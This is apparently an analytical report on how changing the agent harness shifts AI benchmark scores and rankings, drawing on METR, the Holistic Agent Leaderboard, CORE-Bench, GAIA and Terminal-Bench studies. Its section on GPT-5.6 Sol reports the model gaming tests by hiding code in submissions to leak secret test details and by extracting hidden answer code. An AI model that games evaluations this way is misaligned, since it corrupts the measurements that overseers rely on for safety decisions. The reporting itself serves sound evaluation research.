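*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex, and argues that much of the real-world progress between April and December 2025 came from these harnesses rather than better models. The first claim is wrong, because METR had tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, without finding major improvements. In February 2026 it published a fuller comparison, using its new task suite and newer versions of both products.

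METR already had time horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Codex is also a simple loop, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses, including instructions to keep a to-do list. METR added messages telling the agent how much of its token budget it had used, and made the software retry requests that timed out.

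To compare the horizons, METR used *bootstrap samples*, which imitate repetitions of an experiment using the data already collected. In its time-horizon work, METR builds each sample by drawing task families, tasks and runs at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Refitting the curve to each sample gives a slightly different horizon. A clearly better harness will have the longer horizon in nearly every sample, and the usual standard for statistical significance requires at least 97.5 per cent of them.

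Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, almost exactly what we would expect from two equally good harnesses. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, so Triframe was ahead in most samples, but its lead was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence against a very large advantage for the native harnesses, but much weaker evidence against a modest one. On the same suite, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval of 170 to 729. If the second harness had an equally wide interval and the samples for the two were drawn independently, one horizon would have to be about 2.8 times the other for the difference to be significant. Drawing the same tasks for both would remove some of the random variation and allow the test to detect smaller differences. A factor of 2.8 is a large difference to miss, equal to more than six months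 of progress at the pace METR measured for models since 2023, with horizons doubling every 131 days.

Comparing success rates task by task is a more sensitive test than checking whether these intervals overlap. METR made this comparison when it moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, even though the intervals overlapped heavily. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. METR took this as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. On the larger task suite, however, the horizons were almost the same under both harnesses, so the effect may depend on the tasks.

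Too small a token budget could also have lowered the native harnesses' scores. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever harness they used. METR plotted scores against tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures, and the curve for Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. METR therefore reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

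METR inspected the failures and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so it rescored those runs. It also found that GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In one task that limited how often the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its queries in a script but failed to print the results.

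METR's versions of the two products were still rough, and METR thinks prompts encouraging the agents not to give up early might help them moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might also do better in Codex than plain GPT-5, although METR doubts it would more than double the horizon. The comparison covers two models now well behind the frontier.

METR didn't use a single common harness either. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each native harness with the general harness that suited its model better. If METR had run GPT-5 in ReAct, Codex might have compared more favourably. The result supports choosing from a short list of good general harnesses more than it supports using one for everything.

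METR's test also doesn't show that programmers were wrong about the progress of 2025. Programmers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, answering questions and correcting mistakes as the agent works. METR's agents work alone, so a harness that makes supervision easier would not get better results in this test for doing so.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three horizons

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness. A better harness might not have solved this problem. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three horizons, one for each way of counting such runs.

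| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable range |

The longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation to tasks nine times as long. Discarding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

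The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a much larger gap than any harness advantage the February comparison was likely to miss. But the harness may have contributed to the gap, because METR believes that its prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A prompt that forbids exploits more clearly might lead the model to solve honestly some of the tasks it cheated on. Under METR's standard method, this would raise the 11.3-hour figure without any change to the model. An evaluator fitting a harness to GPT-5.6 Sol would have good reason to add such a prompt, and would then have to decide whether to give it to every other model.

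METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which both suggested that the model was not far beyond the existing frontier. The time horizon therefore did little to support the safety decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below High, a lower threshold than Critical, for self-improvement, but treats it as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk.

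### Models that outgrow the test

Even without cheating, METR's suite had become too easy for precise measurement. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had already described the suite as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66. At that level, the suite also can't show much difference between harnesses, because an agent that already solves most of the tasks has little room to improve.

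An evaluator in this position can rely more on the developer. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It added a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic can presumably elicit more from its model than an outsider could in two weeks, but when a score informs a safety decision, a low result on a dangerous ability can spare the developer delay and expense. Scores that the developer also uses in advertising are more reassuring, because it has a commercial reason not to understate them.

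The other response is to write harder tasks. METR updated its measurements on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The figure is third-hand, but it would put the model well above the old 16-hour limit.

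Models did worse where the work required judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Fitting a harness to such tasks would be slow and expensive, because no program can score the results of each new version and METR's researchers would have to read them.

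## How far scores move when only the harness changes

Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 34 of 50 software bugs in one harness and 17 of the same 50 in another. Claude Opus 4.8 solved almost the same share of 80 coding tasks in two harnesses with quite different tools, and METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own harnesses. Each comparison keeps the model and tasks the same and changes the harness, H, so it estimates score(M, H₁, s, g) − score(M, H₂, s, g). Published estimates range from zero to more than 40 points. Much of that range comes from which harness the researchers paired with which model, and some comes from the small number of tasks.

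### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Sonnet 4.5 result comes from the Princeton-led Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For most benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues used a harness that earlier researchers had built for that kind of task, such as SWE-Agent, which has special commands for editing code. They also wrote a generalist harness, with the same tools and prompts for every task, and ran it on three of the nine benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random 50 of the 500 Verified tasks, the specialised harness outscored the generalist one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers, it did so in 9 of 12.

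The leaderboard's page for Sonnet 4.5, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*, lists results from several harnesses on three benchmarks, though the model was not one of the paper's nine.

| Benchmark | Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-Agent | 68.0% | $506 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Generalist | 34.0% | $128 |
| GAIA | Generalist | 74.5% | $178 |
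| GAIA | Open Deep Research | 30.9% | $452 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Code | 62.2% | $68 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent | 37.8% | $97 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Generalist | 33.3% | $85 |

GAIA tests general assistants on questions, many of which require web browsing or reading files. On GAIA, the generalist harness beat a specialised research harness by 44 points, so building a harness for a type of task does not guarantee a higher score.

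Most entries on this leaderboard come from a single run, but on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 per cent on one run and 68 per cent on another in the same harness. Sonnet 4.5's 34-point gap is too large for such run-to-run variation to explain, but a ten-point gap on these 50 tasks would mean very little.

### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench Hard gives the agent the code and data from a published paper. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The leaderboard team ran every model in CORE-Agent until late 2025, when Nicholas Carlini sent them a harness built on Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's account of what followed, compares four Claude models. These are the numbers of tasks solved out of 45, converted from percentages.

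| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | 21 | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 | −4 |

Opus 4.5 rose from 42 per cent in CORE-Agent to 78 per cent in Claude Code. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks in Claude Code, a difference that could easily be chance. The two Sonnet scores in CORE-Agent come from a higher reasoning setting, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. At the default setting, Sonnet 4.5 solved only 17 tasks in CORE-Agent, which would make its gain in Claude Code 11 tasks.

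The team then found faults in nine tasks. Some tests rejected tiny rounding differences, some questions could reasonably be read in more than one way, and one paper's data was no longer online. After the repairs, Opus 4.5 scored 95 per cent in Claude Code. Only the rise from 42 to 78 per cent was due to the harness, because the rest came from changing the grader. The team didn't publish a corrected score for CORE-Agent, which may have lost points to the same faults.

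The team offered two explanations but could not tell which was right. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) later found that, on a corrected version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored about 44 points higher in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent. That result fits both explanations, because OpenAI may also have tuned its model for Codex, or CORE-Agent may be a poor harness for any strong model.

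The leaderboard was designed on the assumption that one harness could work reasonably well for many models. After these results, the team began to consider finding a suitable harness for each model instead.

### GAIA under a preregistered plan

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on five models. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. The first harness was Inspect's standard ReAct loop. In the second, separate roles plan, act and review progress. In the third, the model writes a plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Each model, with reasoning turned off, had three attempts under each harness at 139 questions, 53 from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

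The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst harness on the harder questions.

| Model | Gap, counting API errors as failures | Gap, leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 scored 84 per cent in the plan-act-review harness and 56 per cent in ReAct, which gives the headline difference of 28 points. That difference depends on excluding runs in which Anthropic's API returned an error code that the software couldn't read. Excluding them seems right, because the errors mostly affected the two planning harnesses and had nothing to do with how well those harnesses worked. But the questions that triggered the errors may have been unusual, and removing them changes the mix slightly.

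The ReAct harness also had different tools, with a full web browser instead of the search tool and text editor that both planning harnesses had. The 28 points are still a harness effect, since tools are part of a harness, but they don't show that planning helps. Comparing the two planning harnesses gives better evidence about the loop itself, because their tools were the same. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86 per cent with the separate plan and 75 per cent with the three roles, a gap of 11 points.

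Chance alone produces a gap between the best and worst harness scores, because the difference can never be negative. If three harnesses are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of three points, the gap will average about five points. GPT-5.5's six-point gap is therefore weak evidence of any harness effect, even though the interval Starace calculated excludes zero.

Two other evaluators report gaps of a similar size on coding tasks. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In the Center for AI Safety's tests on 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.4 scored about 4 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, GPT-5.4 mini about 12 and GPT-5.4 nano about 15. If a fifth of the outcomes differed between the two harnesses, the standard error of each gap would be about 1.7 points, so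 the two larger gaps are almost certainly not due to chance.

### Studies that find small gaps

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once each on 50 terminal tasks in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. For the same model, pass rates differed by zero to eight points between harnesses.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief among programmers that a model solves more tasks in its developer's own harness. Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and both also ran in deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models. Each model attempted the same 80 tasks twice in each of its two harnesses. The tasks came from private company code and from programming contests held after the models' documented training cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers.

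The most thorough of these studies is *What Does a Harness Buy?* by Liu and Han (2026). They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran four of the models on 445 others. They cut off the agents' internet access after finding that 71 per cent of early DeepSeek and Qwen runs had fetched the published fix.

| Study and model | Comparison | Tasks × runs | Difference, points | Interval |
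|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaffold Effect*, MiniMax M2.5 | Goose − OpenCode | 50 × 1 | −8.0 | −18 to 0 |
| *Scaffold Effect*, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Goose − OpenCode | 50 × 1 | −2.0 | −12 to +8 |
| Arjmandi, Opus 4.8 | Native − deepagents | 80 × 2 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| Arjmandi, GPT-5.5 | Native − deepagents | 80 × 2 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| Liu and Han, average of four models | Claude Code − mini-SWE-agent | about 445 × 1 or 2 | +0.2 | −0.9 to +1.2 |
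| Liu and Han, Qwen3.8-27B | mini-SWE-agent − OpenCode | 445 × 1 | +9.2 | +6.1 to +12.3 |

Liu and Han's intervals are at the 90 per cent level, and the others are at 95 per cent. Eight of the twelve differences they measured on the larger set were within five points of zero.

Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same harness to measure how much outcomes varied between runs. On the 45 hard tasks, 13 per cent of outcomes typically differed. Switching the harness also changed 13 per cent, and switching the model changed 26 per cent. In 12 cases, two harnesses had different outcomes on a task in both rounds. The same harness did better both times in five of these cases and a different one did better each time in seven, about what chance would produce.

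A repeat of the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash runs shows how easily a single run can mislead. In the first round, the model's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that a team running only that round could have published as a harness effect. Averaged over both rounds, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

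*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used more tasks than any of these studies. The team repaired the benchmark, kept 642 tasks, and ran three open-weight models once in each of mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6 and 96.6 per cent and Kimi K3 between 96.0 and 97.7. Inkling varied more, from 84.1 in Pi to 91.6 in OpenCode.

They calculate that the harness explains 0.3 per cent of the variance in whether a run succeeds, compared with 2.7 per cent for the model and 32 per cent for the task. At their overall pass rate of about 94 per cent, this means that a harness's pass rate typically differs from the average by about 1.3 points, and a model's by about four. Most of the remaining variance comes from single runs succeeding or failing unpredictably, which averages out over hundreds of tasks.

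### A null result on 80 tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs one model on 80 tasks in two harnesses, and the outcome differs on 16 of them, or 20 per cent. Only those 16 can favour one harness over the other. If harness A wins *b* of them and harness B wins *c*, the difference in score over *n* tasks is *d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

SE = √{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²]/*n*}.

With an even split, *b* and *c* are both 8, *d* is zero and the standard error is √(0.20/80) = 0.05, or 5 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −10 to +10 points.

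The difference would be significant under an exact test only if one harness won at least 13 of the 16 tasks on which the outcomes differed, a lead of 12.5 points. If harness A were really 7.5 points better, the most likely split would be 11 to 5, which would not be significant. The true gap would have to be about 14 points for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting a five-point gap with the same probability would take about 630 tasks, if outcomes still differed on a fifth of them.

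Arjmandi's experiment is close to this example. The interval for Opus 4.8 implies a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a five-point advantage for Anthropic's harness is possible. GPT-5.5's outcomes differed less between harnesses, so its interval is narrower, but a five-point gap is still possible. The 50-task comparison of Goose and OpenCode rules out even less. Liu and Han's comparison of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent rules out a gap of more than about one point, but only for the average over those four models.

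The same formula shows that the largest gaps aren't due to chance. Sonnet 4.5's scores on the 50 bug-repair tasks differed by 34 points between the two harnesses. Even if half the tasks had different outcomes under the two harnesses, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the gap would be nearly four times that.

### Broken and unsuitable pairings

Some gaps come from faults in the connection between a model and its harness. The Verified Mini leaderboard has one entry for OpenAI's o3 at 46 per cent and another at zero, although the second run cost $586. A capable model is unlikely to fix none of the 50 bugs in a run that expensive, so the harness probably mishandled its output. GPT-4.1 has entries at 44 and 2 per cent, and o4-mini at high effort has entries at 50 and 2 per cent.

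The adapter that links a harness to a benchmark can also fail. Liu and Han cite a study of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with a full one. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of the benchmark's containers before Pi or OpenCode would install. Without the patches, an evaluator would have recorded failures for tasks the agent never started.

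Transcripts can reveal such faults. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their transcripts and found an obstacle in the harness or its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 per cent of failed runs on three benchmarks. In AssistantBench, a test of web errands, the benchmark's instructions were to return an empty answer when the information couldn't be found, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they were declining to answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. In the customer-service test TAU-bench, one harness could raise scores because its example conversations included real test questions. The team discarded those results after spending $1,000 on them.

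A harness can also work as designed but suit some models badly. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the versions without that training varied far less. Commercial developers presumably train on transcripts from their own products, which could explain part of the gap between Codex and Terminus 2 for the smaller GPT models. On the browsing test Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI built either harness.

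Training for a native harness doesn't always make a model worse elsewhere. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results somewhat favor the second explanation for CORE-Bench, that CORE-Agent had become a bad fit for strong models in general. The evidence is indirect, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and repairing bugs is different work from reproducing a paper.

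*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) suggests another reason a model and harness may work well together. It compared models and harnesses on three sets of command-line and professional tasks. Models started almost all their repairs themselves, so success often depended on whether the harness returned an error in a form they could use. Kimi did best on all three sets in openJiuwen, a harness that catches errors Kimi often makes. A model that rarely makes those errors would gain little from the same feature.

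### Model strength and room to improve

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On GAIA's easier questions, excluding API errors, the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model may manage easy questions in almost any harness but still need help on hard ones. Haiku's gap has a different cause, since some harnesses made an already weak model perform worse.

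Models near a perfect score have little room to gain. If a better harness doubles a model's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures), a model at 50 per cent rises to 67, but a model at 96 per cent rises only to 98. In Dan and colleagues' results, moving from Pi to OpenCode roughly doubled Inkling's odds, a gain of 7.5 points, and raised Kimi K3's by a factor of about 1.8, a gain of only 1.7 points. So the small gaps they found between harnesses for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are poor evidence that the harness would matter as little on harder work.

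### Opposite effects on different tasks

The average of −1.25 points for Opus 4.8 combines two much larger effects. On 61 tasks from company repositories, Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse than deepagents. On 19 contest problems, it did 23.7 points better. Weighted by the number of tasks, these give

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 = −1.25.

With equal numbers of each kind of task, Anthropic's harness would have led by about seven points. Arjmandi cautions that this split was chosen after seeing the data. A test that shuffled the task labels gave *p* = 0.003, which is strong for a pattern found afterwards, but there were only 19 contest problems, and GPT-5.5 solved all of them in both harnesses. The pattern is a good hypothesis for another study to test.

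The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated both effects. Arjmandi first ran all 256 tasks with the two native agents, Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and their results differed on 24. All 24 went into the final 80, so tasks with differing results make up 30 per cent of the test but only 9 per cent of the original set.

Even for one model, the gap between harnesses can change with task difficulty. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in both OpenCode runs, against 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent, a lead of 14 percentage points (90 per cent interval 7 to 23). On the benchmark's other 445 tasks, its scores in the two harnesses differed by less than two points.

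### Limits that only one harness reaches

The nine-point deficit of Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode seems to arise because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a single reply exceeds the maximum output length. Claude Code does, and did so in 52 runs. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at that point, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the maximum and reran the 73 affected tasks twice, the number of passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The improvement was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. This difference between the harnesses would not show up with a model that writes shorter replies.

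Context limits can have the same effect. Without compaction, mini-SWE-agent overflowed Qwen3.8-27B's context window in 11 of 45 hard runs, while the other two harnesses lost at most one run this way. Most of those tasks also failed under the other harnesses, so the overflows had little effect on the score. Lewis had similarly found that managing the transcript mattered a great deal in a small window and very little in a large one.

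The rule for runs that time out can decide which harness appears better. Arjmandi stopped any run still going after 20 minutes and graded whatever repair existed. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs and Anthropic's harness in one. Eleven of those 32 unfinished runs had already produced a correct repair. A plan deposited before the study would have counted timeouts as failures. Deepagents would then have passed 69 runs instead of 80, and Anthropic's harness would have led by nearly six points instead of trailing by one. Both rules are reasonable, but a customer who needs the agent to finish by itself would care more about the result with timeouts counted as failures.

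### Tokens, money and time

Changing the harness often affects token use much more than it affects scores. *The Scaffold Effect* reports that with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose, which used 28,000. The ratio was almost the same with MiniMax M2.5.

I doubt that the real difference is quite that large.

Goose solved 23 or 24 of 50 tasks, so its figure comes to about 13,000 tokens per run, or a little over 700 for each of its 18 turns. A harness that resends a growing transcript should use several times as many, so Goose's counter probably omits much of the repeated input. The study lists differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap.

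Liu and Han calculated costs from the tokens in each run and the developer's list prices. The most expensive harness cost only 8 per cent more than the cheapest for Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. With that model, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 runs and OpenCode 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

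Some of the extra tokens come from the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends at every step. These take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The rest depends on how much history the harness keeps and how many steps the model takes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step added 1,000 tokens to the transcript and neither harness shortened it, the formula for total input given earlier would give about 7.1 million tokens for Claude Code and about 10 million for mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent's total is higher because its 37 extra steps add more tokens than its shorter instructions save. It also used the most tokens in the actual runs.

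The more expensive harness sometimes gets better results. Sonnet 4.5's run on the 50 bug-repair tasks cost four times as much in SWE-Agent as in the generalist harness, but it fixed twice as many bugs, at about $15 per repair against $7.50. Both figures ignore the discount for recently processed text, which SWE-Agent uses, so its real cost was lower. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, though its scores were only 1.5 points apart. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every harness.

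A cost difference between two runs can't be attributed to the harness alone if the model also changed. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the effect of the harness with two runs on Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct for $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use for $1,577. Some of that ninefold difference comes from the models' prices and behavior.

Harnesses also differ in speed. In Arjmandi's completed runs, Opus 4.8 took a median of 392 seconds in Anthropic's harness and 596 in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 took 280 seconds in OpenAI's harness and 420 in deepagents. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace's ReAct harness averaged 22 tool calls and 151 seconds, while the harness with a separate plan averaged about 6 calls and 93 seconds. For Gemini, the harness with a separate plan was the most accurate and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer.

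Cost comparisons can go wrong because harnesses count tokens differently. Some include cached tokens in the input total, and others report them separately. Arjmandi's software assumed they were always separate, so it counted deepagents' cached tokens twice. It recorded a call with 1,000 input tokens, of which 900 were read from the cache and 50 were newly stored there, as 1,950. The first version of the paper reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8 and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus and about 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure remains uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record. Depending on which harness those runs belonged to, deepagents could have cost from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much.

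## When a different harness reorders the models

A better harness can raise every model's score without changing their order. If it takes model A from 40 to 60 per cent and model B from 30 to 50, A leads by ten points with either harness. B overtakes A only if its gain exceeds A's by more than ten points.

A formula separates the two effects. With the settings and the grader fixed, the score of model *i* in harness *j* is

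score(Mᵢ, Hⱼ) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the average of all the scores, aᵢ is how far model *i*'s average over the harnesses lies above μ, and bⱼ is the same for harness *j*'s average over the models. The *interaction*, cᵢⱼ, is what remains. To calculate it, *Harness-Bench* (2026), a study of ten models in seven harnesses, subtracts the model's average and the harness's average from the score and adds μ back. The gap between two models in harness *j* is then

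score(M₁, Hⱼ) − score(M₂, Hⱼ) = (a₁ − a₂) + (c₁ⱼ − c₂ⱼ).

The harness effect bⱼ, however large, cancels when we compare two models' scores under the same harness. The ranking reverses only if the interaction between model and harness raises the weaker model's score, relative to the stronger model's, by more than the stronger model's average lead.

A large average shift in scores between harnesses doesn't necessarily change how the models rank. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes WorkBuddy Bench, which tested seven models in two harnesses, and calls a mean shift of 8.6 points on security tasks enough to reorder the whole leaderboard. But if all seven models had shifted by 8.6 points in the same direction, their order would not have changed. His example of an actual reversal, on coding tasks, is much smaller. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 1.4 points in CodeBuddy Code and trailed it by 0.4 in Claude Code.

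### GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1

On 26 July 2026, Terminal-Bench listed both models in their native harnesses, Codex CLI and Claude Code, and in Terminus 2.

| | Native harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 | 78.2% ± 2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5's lead | +0.3 | −2.2 |

GPT-5.5 trails by an average of 0.95 points across the two columns. The interaction raises that margin by 1.25 points in the native column and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 points in the native column (−0.95 + 1.25) and trails by 2.2 in the other (−0.95 − 1.25).

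This is nominally a reversal, but the evidence for it is very weak. The two leads differ by 2.5 points, which is less than the combined error of about 4.5 points from the four stated errors. In a copy of the Terminal-Bench board from 26 November, Fable 5 leads in both columns, by 83.8 to 83.2 and by 80.5 to 78.0. No score differs by more than 0.7 points between the two versions of the board.

The July board also had a larger reversal between two Google models. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Gemini 3 Pro by 4.4 points in Gemini CLI and trailed it by 4.1 in Terminus 2. By November, the two were tied in Gemini CLI and Gemini 3 Pro led by 8.3 points in Terminus 2. There was no longer a reversal, but the interaction had hardly changed, from 8.5 points in July to 8.3 in November. Its error is nearly six points, so chance could still explain much of it.

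### Reversals that chance can't easily explain

The same November page compares seven older models in both kinds of harness, and here the differences are much larger.

| Model | Native harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.1% | 68.5% | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 54.8% | +22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1% | 63.8% | +6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% | 70.7% | −3.6 |
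| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.1% | 36.9% | +29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 51.5% | +7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.9% | 54.2% | +2.7 |

GPT-5.4 scores 10 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the native harnesses but 16 points lower in Terminus 2. The table doesn't list errors, but if each score has an error of three points, the 26-point swing is more than four times its error. Seven of the 21 pairs of models change order. The page's main leaderboard lists a lower Terminus 2 score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 65.6 per cent, but that would still put it almost 11 points ahead of GPT-5.4.

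The differences vary mainly by developer. OpenAI's models gain 11 to 29 points from their native harness, Anthropic's gain six or seven, and Google's gain or lose less than four. A ranking in Terminus 2 therefore understated how well these OpenAI models perform as products. The problem seems to have shrunk since then. GPT-5.5 lost only about five points in Terminus 2, and Opus 4.8 lost about four.

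Rankings can reverse even without native harnesses. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* tested Qwen and Gemma in both mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent on more than 400 tasks. Gemma led by 7.5 percentage points in mini-SWE-agent, where it alone solved 60 tasks and Qwen alone solved 29. It trailed by 12.9 points in SWE-agent, where it alone solved 15 and Qwen alone solved 68. Each gap has a standard error of a little over two points, so the reversal is real.

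Another reversal in that study probably occurred because a harness mishandled a model's output. The model gpt-oss solved two of 413 tasks in mini-SWE-agent but 59 of 412 in SWE-agent, where it finished ahead of Gemma. All the models are small, and even the best solved only about a quarter of the tasks, so frontier models may behave differently.

### Eight models in four harnesses

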